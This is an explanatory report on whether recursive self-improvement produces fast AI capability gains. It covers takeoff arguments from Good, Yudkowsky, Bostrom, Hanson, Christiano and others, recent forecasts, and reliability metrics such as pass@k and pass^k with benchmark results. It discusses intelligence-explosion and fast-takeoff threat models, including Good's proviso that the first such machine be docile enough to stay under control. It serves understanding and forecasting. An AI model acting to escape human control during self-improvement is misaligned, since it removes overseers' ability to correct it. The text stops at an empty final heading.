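# Whether recursive self-improvement yields rapid gains once a capability is reliably achieved

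## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to improve itself or its successor, and the improved system takes part in the next round. The idea dates from the early 1960s. It matters to forecasters because it affects how long it would take to get from an AI that can barely do a task to one that does it better and more cheaply than any person. Some expect this to happen quickly. They reason that an AI that manages a task once can examine its own performance, refine it, and soon do the task reliably at very little cost. If the task is AI research, the gains might compound into a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman in days to months. Others think that several of these steps are slower or weaker than they seem.

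Suppose a company has an AI agent that repairs software faults. One fault is a crash that happens only when two users save the same file at once. The agent finds a working repair for it on one attempt in ten, and each attempt costs $2 in computing. What has to happen before the agent succeeds every time at a tenth of the cost, and who or what does that work?

If each attempt costs $2 and one in ten succeeds, a working repair costs $20 on average, plus whatever it costs to tell the good repair from the bad ones. If every attempt succeeds, the same repair costs $2. This tenfold saving comes entirely from reliability, since the price of an attempt stays the same. If attempts also become ten times cheaper, the repair costs 20 cents. The answer also depends on what the word "agent" covers.

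### What is inside an agent

The question centres on a language model, which is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on huge collections of text and code to predict how a sequence continues. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes scores for the possible next tokens, and a selection rule picks one, usually with some randomness. The same model can therefore take different routes when given the same fault twice, which is why it can succeed on only one attempt in ten. The success rate, written p, is the share of attempts that succeed.

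An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it stops. It needs a scaffold, an ordinary program around the model that supplies tools, prompts, memory and a procedure. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the program builds a prompt, gets a candidate answer from the model, checks it, and then either returns it or tries again. The checker is whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded. For a software repair, it is often a test suite, a set of small programs that run the repaired code and compare the results with the correct ones. For other tasks, it may be a proof checker, another model or a person.

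Training changes a model's weights. After training a model on text, developers commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The company with the repair agent can run it until the tests pass, which leaves the model unchanged. The average bill stays at $20, about a third of all batches of ten attempts still contain no success, and a weak test suite will let bad repairs through. An engineer, or the agent itself, could write down what worked and store the note in the scaffold, so that the next attempt starts from it. The model's developer could collect successful repairs and train on them. The company could also wait for next year's model, which a large company will have produced using many machines. Sunehag calls success that takes a lot of work "grind",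 and a system's ability to reach the same result with less work its "grasp". Retrying is grind. A good note or a round of training can improve grasp, but the agent itself does the improving in only some of these cases.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Someone who counts the whole workflow will say that the agent now knows how to make the repair, while someone who counts only the weights will say that the stored note taught the model nothing. People use "knows" in both ways, often without noticing, so a claim that "the AI improved" is ambiguous too.

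### Good's argument and the history of the term

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, included self-improvement among its subjects (Hall 2007, *Self-improving AI*). After half a century of failed attempts to build a machine that improves itself, the idea had acquired the nickname "bootstrap fallacy".

Most later writers start from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". He expected explosive scientific progress to follow, and guessed 1978 as the date.

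Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the better-known version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

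The early steps are hard to fault because they follow from the definition. But "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not establish how much better the new machine will be, how long the design will take, or whether the next one will be harder to design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection with formal models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of inputs such as data or computing power.

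Good also starts far beyond an agent that repairs a fault one time in ten, with a machine that already beats everyone at everything, including AI design. He made only a passing remark about reaching that level. If people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support this, and most of the present dispute is about whether something like it is true.

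The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its origin is unclear, but Cunningham and colleagues think it plausibly began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), who was building on Good's work. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave "recursive self-enhancement" as one reason AI might pass the human level very quickly. He defined a "hard takeoff" as a jump from human-equivalent intelligence or below to something far beyond it in days or hours. He used the now-standard phrase in a 2007 chapter, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), for a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. A blog post he published on 1 December 2008 made the phrase more widely known. According to a later summary on the forum LessWrong, he argued there that a process good at developing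 other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself.

Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, says Yudkowsky used the term to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it is running on, and objects to applying it whenever AI automates AI research. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, makes a similar distinction between a "hard" version, in which an AI re-engineers itself while keeping its memories and goals, and an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs.

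"Recursive self-improvement" has taken on other meanings too. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a note sorting out the conflicting meanings. They wrote that everyone agrees the phrase refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserve it for full autonomy.

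Whether recursive self-improvement already exists depends on the definition. If any feedback counts, it has been going on for years, since researchers were using AI to find better training algorithms by 2016. If only full autonomy counts, it had not begun by mid-2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds "We are not there yet". Whether growth is faster than exponential has to be measured, and people disagree about what to measure. Cunningham records that Clark, in his newsletter, separated a "maximalist" version, the autonomous one, from a "more prosaic" version in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely starts to compound.

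This report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense given at the start. Toby Ord (2026) uses it similarly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applying it whether people still do almost all the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. The broad sense has two conditions: the AI must help to make the improvement, and the improved system must take part in the next round. A mix of agents, people and automated tests can meet both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself, and that a growing share of AI labour does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. The broad definition is useful here because it leaves open the speed of the process, which is in dispute. Sunehag uses the term "recursive gain" for a stronger property, which holds when an improvement lets the improved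 system make the next comparable improvement with less work.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who expects AI to improve fast once it can do a task may mean that it will soon master that task, that its skill will transfer to other tasks, or that each improvement will speed up the next.

Rapid mastery means that a system improves quickly at a task it has begun to perform. This clearly happens on some tasks. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the two scores belong to different models, and Anthropic's engineers built the later one with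 growing help from earlier models. The exercise therefore shows fast gains on a task, but not that a system made them by studying its own attempts.

Transfer means that such gains carry over to other tasks, including the task of improving AI. Rapid mastery can occur without transfer. Suppose the repair agent goes from fixing a fault in one of ten attempts to fixing it in all ten because the scaffold now holds a note naming the file and line to change. The agent is no better at fixing any other fault. Training may lead a model to recall answers it has already seen or to learn a method that saves work across many tasks.

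Research tasks raise the same problem. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in around a week, and the agents recovered 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their models by separating narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become much better at AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work, or better at certain kinds of optimisation without helping with the others that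 AI progress needs.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up through its own feedback, without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Even if the agent's skills carry over to AI research, this acceleration is not guaranteed. For example, each improvement might double the pace at which a laboratory works, while the next improvement needs three times as much work as the last. If the first interval between improvements is 100 days, the next two are 150 and 225 days, so progress slows even though the AI helps more each time.

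Sunehag notes that progress can accelerate even while comparable improvements need more and more total work, because more people, machines and shared knowledge go into making them. As long as AI companies keep adding staff and computers, a faster pace of releases is therefore weak evidence that the feedback could sustain itself.

### Where the clock starts

"Once it can do the task" can mean the first success or the first dependable success. Ajeya Cotra makes a similar distinction for whole sectors of the economy, in definitions that Cunningham collects. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely produce its output without people, "painstakingly limping along by themselves". It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing all the humans.

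Suppose the repair agent first succeeds in January, succeeds nine times in ten by June, and reaches 99 in 100 only two years after its first success. Rapid mastery looks doubtful if we count from the first success, because dependability took two years. Counting from the first dependable success leaves out those two years. The remaining questions are how soon the repair becomes cheap and whether the agent goes on to outperform people. Both changes could happen within months, but a forecaster who predicted them correctly would not have predicted how long dependability took.

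The word "reliably" makes the distinction between a first success and dependable performance even less clear. Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete" is doubling roughly every four months. METR's headline measure of this kind, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which is well beyond a first success but far from dependable.

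For AI research, the right starting point probably depends on the task. If an agent finds a faster training algorithm in only one attempt out of ten, every later model can still use the discovery, provided that a sound, easy-to-run checker can identify it. An agent supervising a month-long training run unattended is of little use at that success rate, because each failure wastes a month. Feedback could therefore begin at the first success in some parts of AI development, but only after the last few failures are eliminated in others.

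## The case for rapid gains and the case against

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, so the dispute is mostly about whether each round of improvement brings the next one sooner.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the fullest early case for a fast takeoff. He framed the issue as one of returns on investment, in which an AI uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these let it think more.

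1. An AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
2. It can make them with computing power that it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. So once an AI is good enough at AI design, its abilities will climb steeply and soon.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no delay, the count would have doubled every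 tenth of a second.

The return on each round is separate from the generation time, which is how long a round takes. An AI that gains 10 per cent per round doubles its ability in a little over seven rounds. That is about seven weeks if a round takes a week, or seven years if it takes a year. Yudkowsky expects both a high return and short rounds.

His main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later gains in intelligence do not seem to have needed exponentially more selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also cites chess, where the computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 running at 11.8 billion operations per second, and the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at about a fifth of that speed.

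Both examples support the idea that better design can achieve a lot without more hardware. Neither involves reinvestment, since people wrote the chess programs and natural selection did not itself improve. Yudkowsky thinks this strengthens his case, because if steady outside pressure produced good returns, a system that also reinvests its gains should do better still. That is plausible, but it assumes that the next gains are about as easy to find as the last.

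### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the issue into one line in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As the system gets smarter, it supplies more of that effort, so optimization power grows. If recalcitrance stays low, intelligence rises faster and faster. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

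In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) models a system's rate of improvement as its effort divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make more intelligent. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linear if it rises in proportion to intelligence. Suppose a system starts at level 10, its effort each year equals its level, and its recalcitrance starts at 2. It gains 10/2 = 5 in the first year, reaching level 15. In the second year, it gains 15/2 = 7.5 if recalcitrance is still 2, but only 15/3 = 5 if recalcitrance has risen to 3 in proportion to intelligence.

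| Recalcitrance | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves each time the level doubles | 10 | 15 | 26 | 61 | 245 |
| Stays at 2 | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 51 |
| Rises in proportion to the level | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Rises with the square of the level | 10 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 23 |

The first year's growth would not tell an observer which row applied.

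Benthall thinks recalcitrance becomes prohibitive for an AI that works only on itself. Such a system could get better at predicting the world by calculating more exactly, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or using better data. But its calculations cannot become more than perfectly exact, and its hardware limits their speed. It also cannot intelligently improve its starting assumptions without evidence, which has to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but the argument does not establish how far away they are. Yudkowsky thinks human brains are poorly designed for most of what people now do with them, which would leave a lot of room for improvement above the human level. AI companies also buy hardware and collect data, so an AI that works only on itself is not the most important case.

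Some commenters on *Superintelligence 6* had a better objection to Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance, which rested partly on the claim that a new human-level AI could quickly read the internet or run on much more hardware. One asked why developers would have left such easy gains unused on the way to human level. Developers did in fact train language models on much of the internet long before the models could do useful research. Another commenter suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use these resources until some key algorithm worked, but admitted that this jump would then need its own explanation.

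### Copies, speed and better design

There are also practical reasons to expect fast gains from software. The company with the repair agent can start a thousand copies in an afternoon and run them overnight against its test suite. If one copy writes a useful note, every copy can have it by morning, whereas human engineers would each have to learn it. Correcting a fault in the shared weights or scaffold fixes it in every copy.

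In his early 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up most of it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that an employee of one such company had used internal AI tools to make around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

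Running a thousand copies of a model produces less than a thousand times as much research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert pointed out that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to have similar ideas. And if the test suite is weak, bad notes reach every copy as quickly as good ones.

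Yudkowsky would agree with much of this. He thinks that adding more minds helps less than making minds faster or larger, and that designing them better helps most. His case therefore depends mainly on AI systems finding better designs, and Lambert doubts that they will soon make such discoveries.

### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and a volume by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala collects the exchange. Yudkowsky summarises Hanson as holding that progress comes from a huge number of contributors who each add a little, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, the first human-level AI would be one more contributor among billions. It and its rivals would get most of their improvements from the rest of the economy, so no single project would get far ahead.

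Hanson still expected fast growth. He inferred from about four earlier jumps in the pace of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, that another might be due within a century or so, and that total output would then double every week to month. He thought the workers in this economy would be software copies of scanned human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning, which makes this part look less relevant, but his point about many contributors doesn't depend on it.

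Yudkowsky replied that how far one AI project could pull ahead of others depends on whether improvements spread. China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at 3, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. But early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because improvements to human brains never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. An AI project with secret methods, or code that no other system could use, might pull ahead in the same way. He conceded that chess programs had improved faster once their authors shared code, and that Hanson's scenario was "not completely unthinkable".

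The industry of 2026 fits neither picture well. Lambert describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating their hold on the best models. This is more concentrated than the economy Hanson describes, but no single project has moved far ahead of the others.

### Do the old growth curves still apply?

Hanson also argued that forecasters should stick to ideas and growth curves that have already held up in familiar cases, because it is easy to invent abstractions about things nobody has seen. Yudkowsky replied with the economist Robert Lucas's point that the known trade-off between inflation and unemployment broke down in the 1970s because people changed their expectations when the US central bank changed its policy. Yudkowsky thought the growth curves for computing might break down too, since they describe what human engineers achieved with brains that never got faster.

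Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive calculation in which computers double in speed every 18 months while humans do the research. If the researchers ran on those computers, the doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, and the total would never exceed 36 months. He does not believe these figures, but he takes them as a sign that smooth progress under human researchers is weak evidence of what follows once AI does the research.

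I think this reply succeeds in removing a reason to expect steady growth, but it doesn't give a reason to expect an explosion. Yudkowsky's own list of evidence includes the fact that Intel had to spend exponentially more money and researcher time on each generation of chips, so the work was getting harder all along. The reply also gets weaker with time, because AI now does a growing share of AI research, and the longer progress stays smooth as that share rises, the stronger the evidence against a sudden break.

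### Whether a weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over as the main defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already have most of its effects. He concludes that no single step should make an enormous difference. By this argument, a system that is mediocre at improving AI will arrive before one that is good at it, and AI research will speed up gradually.

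Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than recent economic growth. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, suggests defining a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, whereas the world economy was doubling roughly every fifteen years when Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

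Fast-takeoff proponents mostly dispute the premise about effects, arguing that a slightly worse mind may achieve far less. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically very similar, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Christiano gives this some weight, but replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas developers aim for useful abilities and should pick up the intermediate gains that evolution passed over. Yudkowsky also expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a self-improving AI either stalls without outside help or takes off. He thinks the range in which it makes slow and steady progress may be narrow. The two were still arguing over terms in a 2021 exchange, where Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to describe a slower takeoff as faster progress, because people who expect a slower takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to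 come later.

The record so far supports the premise that weaker versions of a capability come first. On Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code, models' results rose from a threefold speedup to 16.5-fold, 30-fold and then 52-fold, according to Clark in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), although the whole increase took only eleven months.

The premise about effects is less certain, partly because of reliability. A small rise in success rate can make a useless system usable when each failure is expensive, as with an agent that supervises month-long training runs. Smooth progress in success rates could therefore lead to quite sudden changes in which tasks laboratories hand over to AI.

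### Friction inside the loop

Lambert concedes more to the other side than most critics do. He says models are already improving themselves, engineering is becoming automated, and basic model research will follow. But he thinks recursive self-improvement in the strong sense requires a closed loop, gains that grow with each round, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to prevent all three, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

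One source of friction is that agents do best when they have a single number to improve, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training (the stages after a model's initial training on text) lies in getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that searched for better model designs, but the software never changed his job. People will also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

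Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about speeding up only part of a process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and 20 spent choosing what to try and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. Even if coding becomes instant, the project still takes 20 days, so faster coding alone can never make it more than five times faster. But AI may later take over some of the remaining 20 days as well.

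Friction can slow growth without making it linear. In Bostrom's ratio, a fixed loss of efficiency means a higher but still constant recalcitrance, so growth stays exponential at a slower rate. Growth becomes linear only if the losses increase as the systems improve. Lambert claims that they do. He writes that more computing power and more agents bring "more loss and repetition", and he cites an argument by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen that intelligence gets harder to understand the more science learns about it. His examples are good evidence of friction, but they do not show that it increases fast enough to make growth linear.

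### How observers saw it in 2026

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a frontier model would be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, and a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He thinks most AI progress comes from unglamorous engineering, in which researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI can already do much of that, so even fairly uncreative systems should be able to advance the field, though more slowly. He allowed for delay because, as of May 2026, he had not seen AI produce ideas that transformed a field, although he found its early results in mathematics suggestive. Many more such results have followed. If 2028 ends without an automated successor, he will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency that people must fix. His forecast does not include an estimate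 of how much faster progress would become once models could train their successors.

Ball cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that each year better methods let a laboratory get about four times as much out of the same computing power. Ball thought automated researchers might raise that yearly multiple only to 4.8, or might double it to 8. If gains scaled with the number of researchers, ten times as many would raise it to 40, which he considered unlikely because human researchers had probably found most of the practical gains already. Over three years, multiples of 4, 4.8, 8 and 40 compound to about 64, 111, 512 and 64,000. Each increase is a one-time step to a faster steady rate, so even the largest would not by itself be self-sustaining acceleration. Ball also thought outsiders might not notice a large speed-up, since most people already cannot keep track of AI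 progress.

Clark and Lambert interpret PostTrainBench differently. It tests how well AI agents can train small open models to score highly on a set of benchmarks. In spring 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, against 51 per cent for versions that professional researchers had trained. Clark called this "already quite meaningful". Lambert liked the test but expected progress on it to become distorted very quickly.

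Disagreements like this came up repeatedly at a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Toner and colleagues describe two main camps among the researchers, forecasters and policy experts who attended. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Behind these views the organisers found four pictures of how automation might go:

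- AI takes over more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next.
- AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
- Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The participants found that new evidence might not settle the matter, because each camp can explain away whatever seems to contradict its view. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, the slow camp blames limited general intelligence, while the fast camp blames poor tools that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the fast camp sees the self-improvement loop getting stronger. The slow camp replies that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so the field will just reach the next obstacle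 sooner.

The participants thought it would still help to track the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard, since a faster fall would suggest that automation is speeding up research. It would also help to know whether human researchers keep moving on to new tasks that AI cannot do, and whether AI systems need less data to learn unfamiliar tasks as AI research becomes more automated, which would help show how well their skills transfer. Evidence on whether AI can choose research directions and run whole programmes is the hardest to get, and there may be little of it until shortly before full automation. Companies also hold most of the relevant data. The participants broadly agreed that an explosive scenario was possible and that it justified preparation.

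### Who accepts which claim

None of these writers used the division into rapid mastery, transfer and self-sustaining acceleration, so the positions below are inferences from their arguments.

| | Rapid mastery | Transfer | Self-sustaining acceleration | What they would expect to see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, past a threshold | Yes, through better general algorithms | Yes, probably within one project | Systems that stall without human help, then one that pulls away |
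| Bostrom | Yes, if recalcitrance is low | Yes | Yes, if recalcitrance stays low | A steep rise once a system does most of the work of improving itself |
| Hanson | Not the main issue | Yes, as many parties trade improvements | A step up to a faster rate across the economy | Small leads, much trade, and output that doubles within weeks or months |
| Christiano | Yes, by way of weaker versions | Yes | Yes, but it builds up gradually | A four-year doubling of the economy before any one-year doubling |
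| Lambert | Yes, on narrow tasks | Doubtful | No | Roughly linear progress, and less and less from each extra agent |
| Clark | Yes, in engineering | Probably enough to automate AI research | Leaves the speed open | A model that trains its own successor, more likely than not by the end of 2028 |
| Ball | Yes, in engineering | Partly | Leaves it open | Larger yearly efficiency gains that most outsiders may miss |
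| CSET participants | Yes, on well-chosen tasks | Divided | Divided | Either compounding gains or a plateau, with little warning of which |

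## Measuring success once and success every time

Rapid mastery is the easiest of the three claims to test, but the result depends on how one counts successes. Suppose the repair agent now fixes the fault on 70 per cent of attempts. A company that runs it three times and needs one good repair gets one 97.3 per cent of the time. If three customers report the fault and the agent gets one attempt for each, all three get a working repair only 34.3 per cent of the time.

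### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers call the larger figure pass@3 and the smaller one pass^3. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.7, the probability that three attempts all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so pass@3 is 97.3 per cent. The probability that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so pass^3 is 34.3 per cent. The gap widens with more attempts, and at k = 10, pass@k is above 99.99 per cent while pass^k is below 3 per cent.

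Pass@k matters when a checker can pick out the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm, as with code that is run against a sound test suite before anyone uses it. Pass^k is the better guide for work like issuing refunds, where a correct refund on the third attempt does not undo two wrong ones.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run a task N times and count the successes, c. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out the standard estimators:

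pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If seven of ten attempts succeeded, then of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, one contains only failures and 35 contain only successes. The estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is therefore 119/120, or 99.2 per cent, and of three successes 35/120, or 29.2 per cent. These formulas give the right answer on average. Cubing the observed rate of 0.7 is simpler, but it tends to overestimate the chance of three successes, because a lucky set of attempts raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. If the true p is 0.7, cubing the rate from ten attempts gives 38.6 per cent on average instead of 34.3.

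### What an average conceals

Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and Milletarì and Kundu warn against using a whole benchmark's average success rate in them. For example, suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of its tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average is 50 per cent and its pass^20 is about 33 per cent, nearly all from the tasks it always completes. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has the same average, but its pass^20 is about one in a million.

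The two agents need different improvements. With retries and a good checker, the agent that is equally erratic on all tasks could complete almost every one. These would help the other agent with only a third of its tasks, because it already completes another third reliably and can't do the rest.

Real agents look more like the mixed case. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 per cent time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task, so "always" doesn't establish that an agent is fully reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent on a task would still succeed six times in a row about half the time.

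The pattern extends well beyond GPT-5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If a system's chance of success depended only on a task's length and each run were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 per cent. Much of the apparent unreliability in an average success rate therefore reflects a stable difference between tasks the system can do and tasks it can't.

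This also affects how much to trust a benchmark score, because rerunning tasks does not add new ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks made the margin of error about a third of its proper size.

### Twenty attempts at each of 507 office tasks

Researchers at Microsoft and several universities first released Thinkingbox in August 2026 to measure the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had each agent try 507 tasks 20 times each, covering retail, travel, car insurance and internal company support. In a typical task, a customer played by another language model asks for a booking change, and the agent has to look up the records, follow the company's policy, ask for missing details and make the change. A checker compares the final database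 with the correct one, so a change to the wrong customer's record counts as a failure.

| Model | Average success | pass^20 | Tasks always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
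| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the average rose by 12 points and pass^20 by 35. Li and colleagues computed pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. This method somewhat overestimates pass^20, but direct counts also show a large increase, from 44 tasks solved on all 20 attempts by GPT-5.2 to 231 by GPT-6 Astra.

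The counts also show that GPT-6 Astra both succeeded and failed more consistently than GPT-5.2. It failed every attempt at 147 tasks, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.2. On the tasks that each model solved only sometimes, both succeeded about half the time. Almost all of the difference between them is in the number of such tasks, which fell from 386 to 129. A company could let GPT-6 Astra do many more tasks unsupervised, but it would have to find out which tasks the model solves reliably.

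So reliability can rise much faster than average success from one model to another, but it doesn't always. OpenAI's models did not improve steadily. GPT-5.4 had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra but a much lower pass^20, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.4 on both.

The comparison cannot identify the cause because these models differ in many ways at once. The results don't separate the effects of larger size, better data, more reinforcement learning or a change in how readily the model varies its approach. They also provide no evidence that GPT-6 Astra became dependable by reviewing its own attempts. Milletarì and Kundu make a cleaner comparison by testing a single open model before and after reinforcement learning on separate Thinkingbox tasks. Its average success rose, but its pass@20 hardly changed.

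Some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency may come from the simulated customer. Li and colleagues had two language models check the customer's replies. The checkers flagged 24 per cent of its replies to GPT-5.2 for making an unsupported or contradictory claim, compared with 6 per cent across all the models audited. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of such flags, and the audit did not include GPT-6 Astra.

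The test also shows that the measured success rate depends heavily on the checker. In 81 per cent of nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had ended the conversation normally and changed something in the database. A company that looked only for those signs would have counted most of the failures as successes.

### Consistency apart from success

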